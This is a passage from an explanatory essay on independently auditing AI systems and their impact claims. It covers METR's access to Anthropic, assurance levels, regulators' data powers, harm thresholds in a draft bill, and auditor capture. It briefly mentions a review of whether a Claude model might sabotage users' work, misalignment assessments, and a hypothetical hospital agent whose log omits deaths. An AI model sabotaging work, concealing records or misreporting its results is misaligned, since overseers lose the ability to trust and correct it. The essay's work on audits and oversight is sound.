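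Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it, and did neither, although METR made minor changes after the company's comments. The terms have since improved. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors have, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). The company cannot veto what they publish about risk.

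### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor took on trust. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for claims about safety and security. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the non-profit institute AVERI to promote independent audits of AI companies.

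| Level | Length and estimated cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Carelessness and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion |
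| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

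At AAL-1, an auditor would largely accept the hospital agent's log. An AAL-2 auditor would compare samples of the log with other evidence and have a fair chance of finding the missing deaths and the closed files. An AAL-4 auditor could also be nearly certain that nobody had altered the records. But the levels measure how well an audit resists error and deception by the company, and the baseline for an impact tally can be wrong even when everyone is honest. An AAL-4 auditor could prove that every entry in the log was authentic and still approve a figure far above 105 by accepting the old survival rate of 50 percent as the baseline. An audited tally therefore needs a separate grade for its baseline, with a randomised trial receiving the highest grade and an unadjusted before-and-after comparison one of the lowest.

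### What regulators can demand

American regulators can't demand all the data these steps require, even for cars. In June 2026, after Reuters reported on Tesla's safety figures, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal pointed out in a letter to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, that it doesn't require manufacturers to submit their public safety statistics for independent verification (Senator Markey's office, 2026). A company can comply fully with the crash-reporting order while misrepresenting how safe its cars are.

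The senators urged NHTSA to make companies report:

- the number of vehicles in use and the miles they drive
- the severity of crashes, the type of road and the operating conditions
- the data and methods behind any public safety claim
- incidents without a crash, such as blocking an ambulance, stopping suddenly or breaking traffic laws

With mileage data, outsiders could calculate crash rates for every company, not only for Waymo. Data on incidents without a crash would reveal harms that crash tallies omit, such as a death that may result when a driverless car delays an ambulance. But all of these data describe automated vehicles. An auditor would still need equally detailed mileage for human drivers, by street and time of day, which no manufacturer can supply.

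NHTSA regards its order as an early warning of defects, not a way to produce comparative scorecards. That purpose is reasonable for crash reports, but it leaves nobody responsible for checking the comparisons companies advertise. The senators also asked whether NHTSA had ever evaluated Tesla's claims that its software is seven or ten times safer than human driving, or requested the data behind them.

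The European Union has stronger powers over general-purpose AI models. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Testing a model can reveal what it is capable of doing, but not how many people a hospital's agent saved last year, because that depends on the patients, the staff and the alternative treatment.

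The same law provides for a "conformity assessment" before companies sell AI for high-risk uses such as decisions about medical care (Fortune, 2026). That assessment comes too early to verify a tally, since the system has no results yet, but it would be a good time to settle the baseline and the format of the log.

### Legal thresholds in deaths and dollars

Some proposed laws would make a government's powers depend on an estimate of harm. In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft US bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of "catastrophic risk". The term covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's advanced model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage,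 in a single incident. Federal officials could block a model only after establishing that the danger was imminent and that no alternative could prevent it.

Suppose analysts estimate that one model has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people, and that another has a 90 percent chance of causing one that kills 40. The expected deaths are 100 and 36. The second model falls below the threshold no matter how likely its accident is. The first exceeds it only if a 1 percent chance counts as "material", and the definition gives no number. If the company's analysts put the chance at 0.1 percent and the government's put it at 5 percent, someone has to choose between two estimates of an event that has never happened.

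The other terms need estimates or judgements too. If a faulty update kills two patients in each of 40 hospitals, the 80 deaths exceed the threshold only if the failures count as a single incident. If nurses could have caught the wrong doses, lawyers will argue about whether the model "materially" contributed. Whether an alternative could prevent the harm is a counterfactual question that a successful order would not resolve. If officials block a model and nobody dies, the company can say that nobody would have died without the order.

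Critics of the draft mostly objected that the bar is too high, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called it "absurdly" high. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the thresholds came from existing California law, that the bill would not remove companies' liability, and that it may be time to re-evaluate the numbers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also discusses the draft in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and agrees that the company could have handled it better.

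Lowering the threshold from 50 people to 10 would let officials act on smaller dangers, but they would still have to estimate the danger first. Such a law needs to specify who makes the estimate, who else checks it, and what data the company must hand over. Otherwise the company will usually have the only detailed estimate, because it has most of the data.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies object that an audit would expose information useful to competitors, and hospitals have to protect patients' privacy. The usual answer is to show the auditor more than the public sees. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work, Anthropic provided a version with five passages missing from the public one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR could state that, except where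 it noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

A statement like that is valuable because readers can use it to judge whether the missing material matters, as it sometimes does. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

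Auditing an impact tally requires less confidential information than a safety review of this kind. To check crashes per mile, an auditor needs dates, places, injuries and mileage, none of which reveals how the software works. The senators complained that Tesla regularly withholds crash details as confidential business information, and noted that NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether confidentiality claims are valid. A regulator could reject such claims for the facts a tally depends on.

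Patients' privacy is a better reason for restricting access, but an auditor can match the agent's log with insurance records on the hospital's own computers and take away only the totals. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about data without revealing the data, may eventually help too. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes early work on them. A company could use one to show that the agent now treating patients is the version the auditor examined. But because a proof about the log covers only what somebody recorded, it could not show that the log includes every death.

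### Cost and the shortage of auditors

At $300,000, an AAL-1 audit of the hospital's agent would cost about $270 per patient, which is a lot for a one-line report, but that estimate is for auditing an advanced AI developer and includes tests of dangerous abilities that a hospital wouldn't need. Sampling also keeps the cost from growing with the tally. A random sample of 200 files estimates the share with errors to within about 7 percentage points, whether it comes from 1,100 patients or a million, so auditing a large system can cost a few cents per case.

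The depth of the audit should depend on what people will do with the number. A claim in a brochure may need only a check of the baseline and the arithmetic. If a hospital plans to replace its night doctors because of the figure of 300, it should pay for a full audit or a trial. Preparing for outside review also has some value in itself. Anthropic found its fourth security incident while gathering transcripts for METR.

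Finding qualified auditors may be harder than paying them. Fortune lists a shortage of qualified people among the obstacles to AVERI's plan. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors and a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that privacy and consumer agencies probably also lack the expertise to investigate misleading disclosures about AI training data. It recommends that laws not require unverifiable disclosures unless they also create a way to verify them.

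Much of the work on an impact tally doesn't require AI specialists, and the people who can do it are easier to find. Epidemiologists can estimate how many patients would have died without the system, and actuaries and crash researchers can build benchmarks for drivers. The insurance institute needed no access to Waymo's software for its study. Expertise in AI matters most for the agent's log, where the auditor has to know what the system might have failed to record. The company's own staff will have to do part of this work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but not replace them. It is right about logs, because an auditor can't check one that the company never kept.

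### Capture

An auditor may grow too close to the company to criticise it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators, have government backing.

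The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because six people with company laptops can look at almost anything, but only for as long as Anthropic lets them. There is less evidence that the social ties have softened METR's conclusions. METR called Anthropic's case for low risk far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, which a reviewer under Anthropic's influence would be unlikely to publish. It also publishes the terms of its access so that readers can take them into account. When METR (2026) revised an earlier review because Anthropic was changing its report, it released both versions and an appendix on the differences.

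The experiment in Gujarat suggests that how auditors are assigned and paid affects what they report, and rules can change those arrangements more easily than they can change friendships. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. They also recommend waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. For the hospital, an insurer or a health ministry could choose the auditor and pay for the audit. An insurer that has to pay for the agent may prefer a low number, so it shouldn't choose the baseline alone.

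### The auditor cannot see the counterfactual either

No auditor can observe what would have happened to the 1,100 patients without the agent. In the worked example, outside records corrected the number of survivors, but the baselines of 65 and 75 percent remained estimates. A sceptic could say that the audit has only replaced the hospital's guess with the auditor's.

An auditor can at least measure how wrong the guess tends to be by testing the method that predicts survival under the doctors on years before the agent arrived, when the doctors' results are known. If its predictions for those years missed by up to 4 percentage points, the auditor should allow for an error of about 44 patients in 1,100, on top of chance. The agent's estimated effect compared with the doctors would then range from roughly 89 fewer survivors to 79 more, which is wide but still excludes 300. The test can't be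 repeated for the baseline of no treatment unless some similar patients went untreated, so the figure of 105 deserves less confidence.

Two teams could also choose their adjustments without seeing each other's results. If one team's estimate for the doctors is 75 percent and the other's is 70, the difference is 55 lives, and readers should see both estimates. Agreement would be reassuring only if the teams had used different data.

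Auditors can also arrange for better evidence next year. The hospital could randomly assign each new patient to the agent or to a doctor. With 1,100 patients split evenly and survival near 75 percent, the confidence interval around the difference in survival would be about 5 percentage points either way, which is narrow enough to detect a large advantage but not a small one. Five hospitals of the same size could reduce that to about 2.3 points by pooling their patients.
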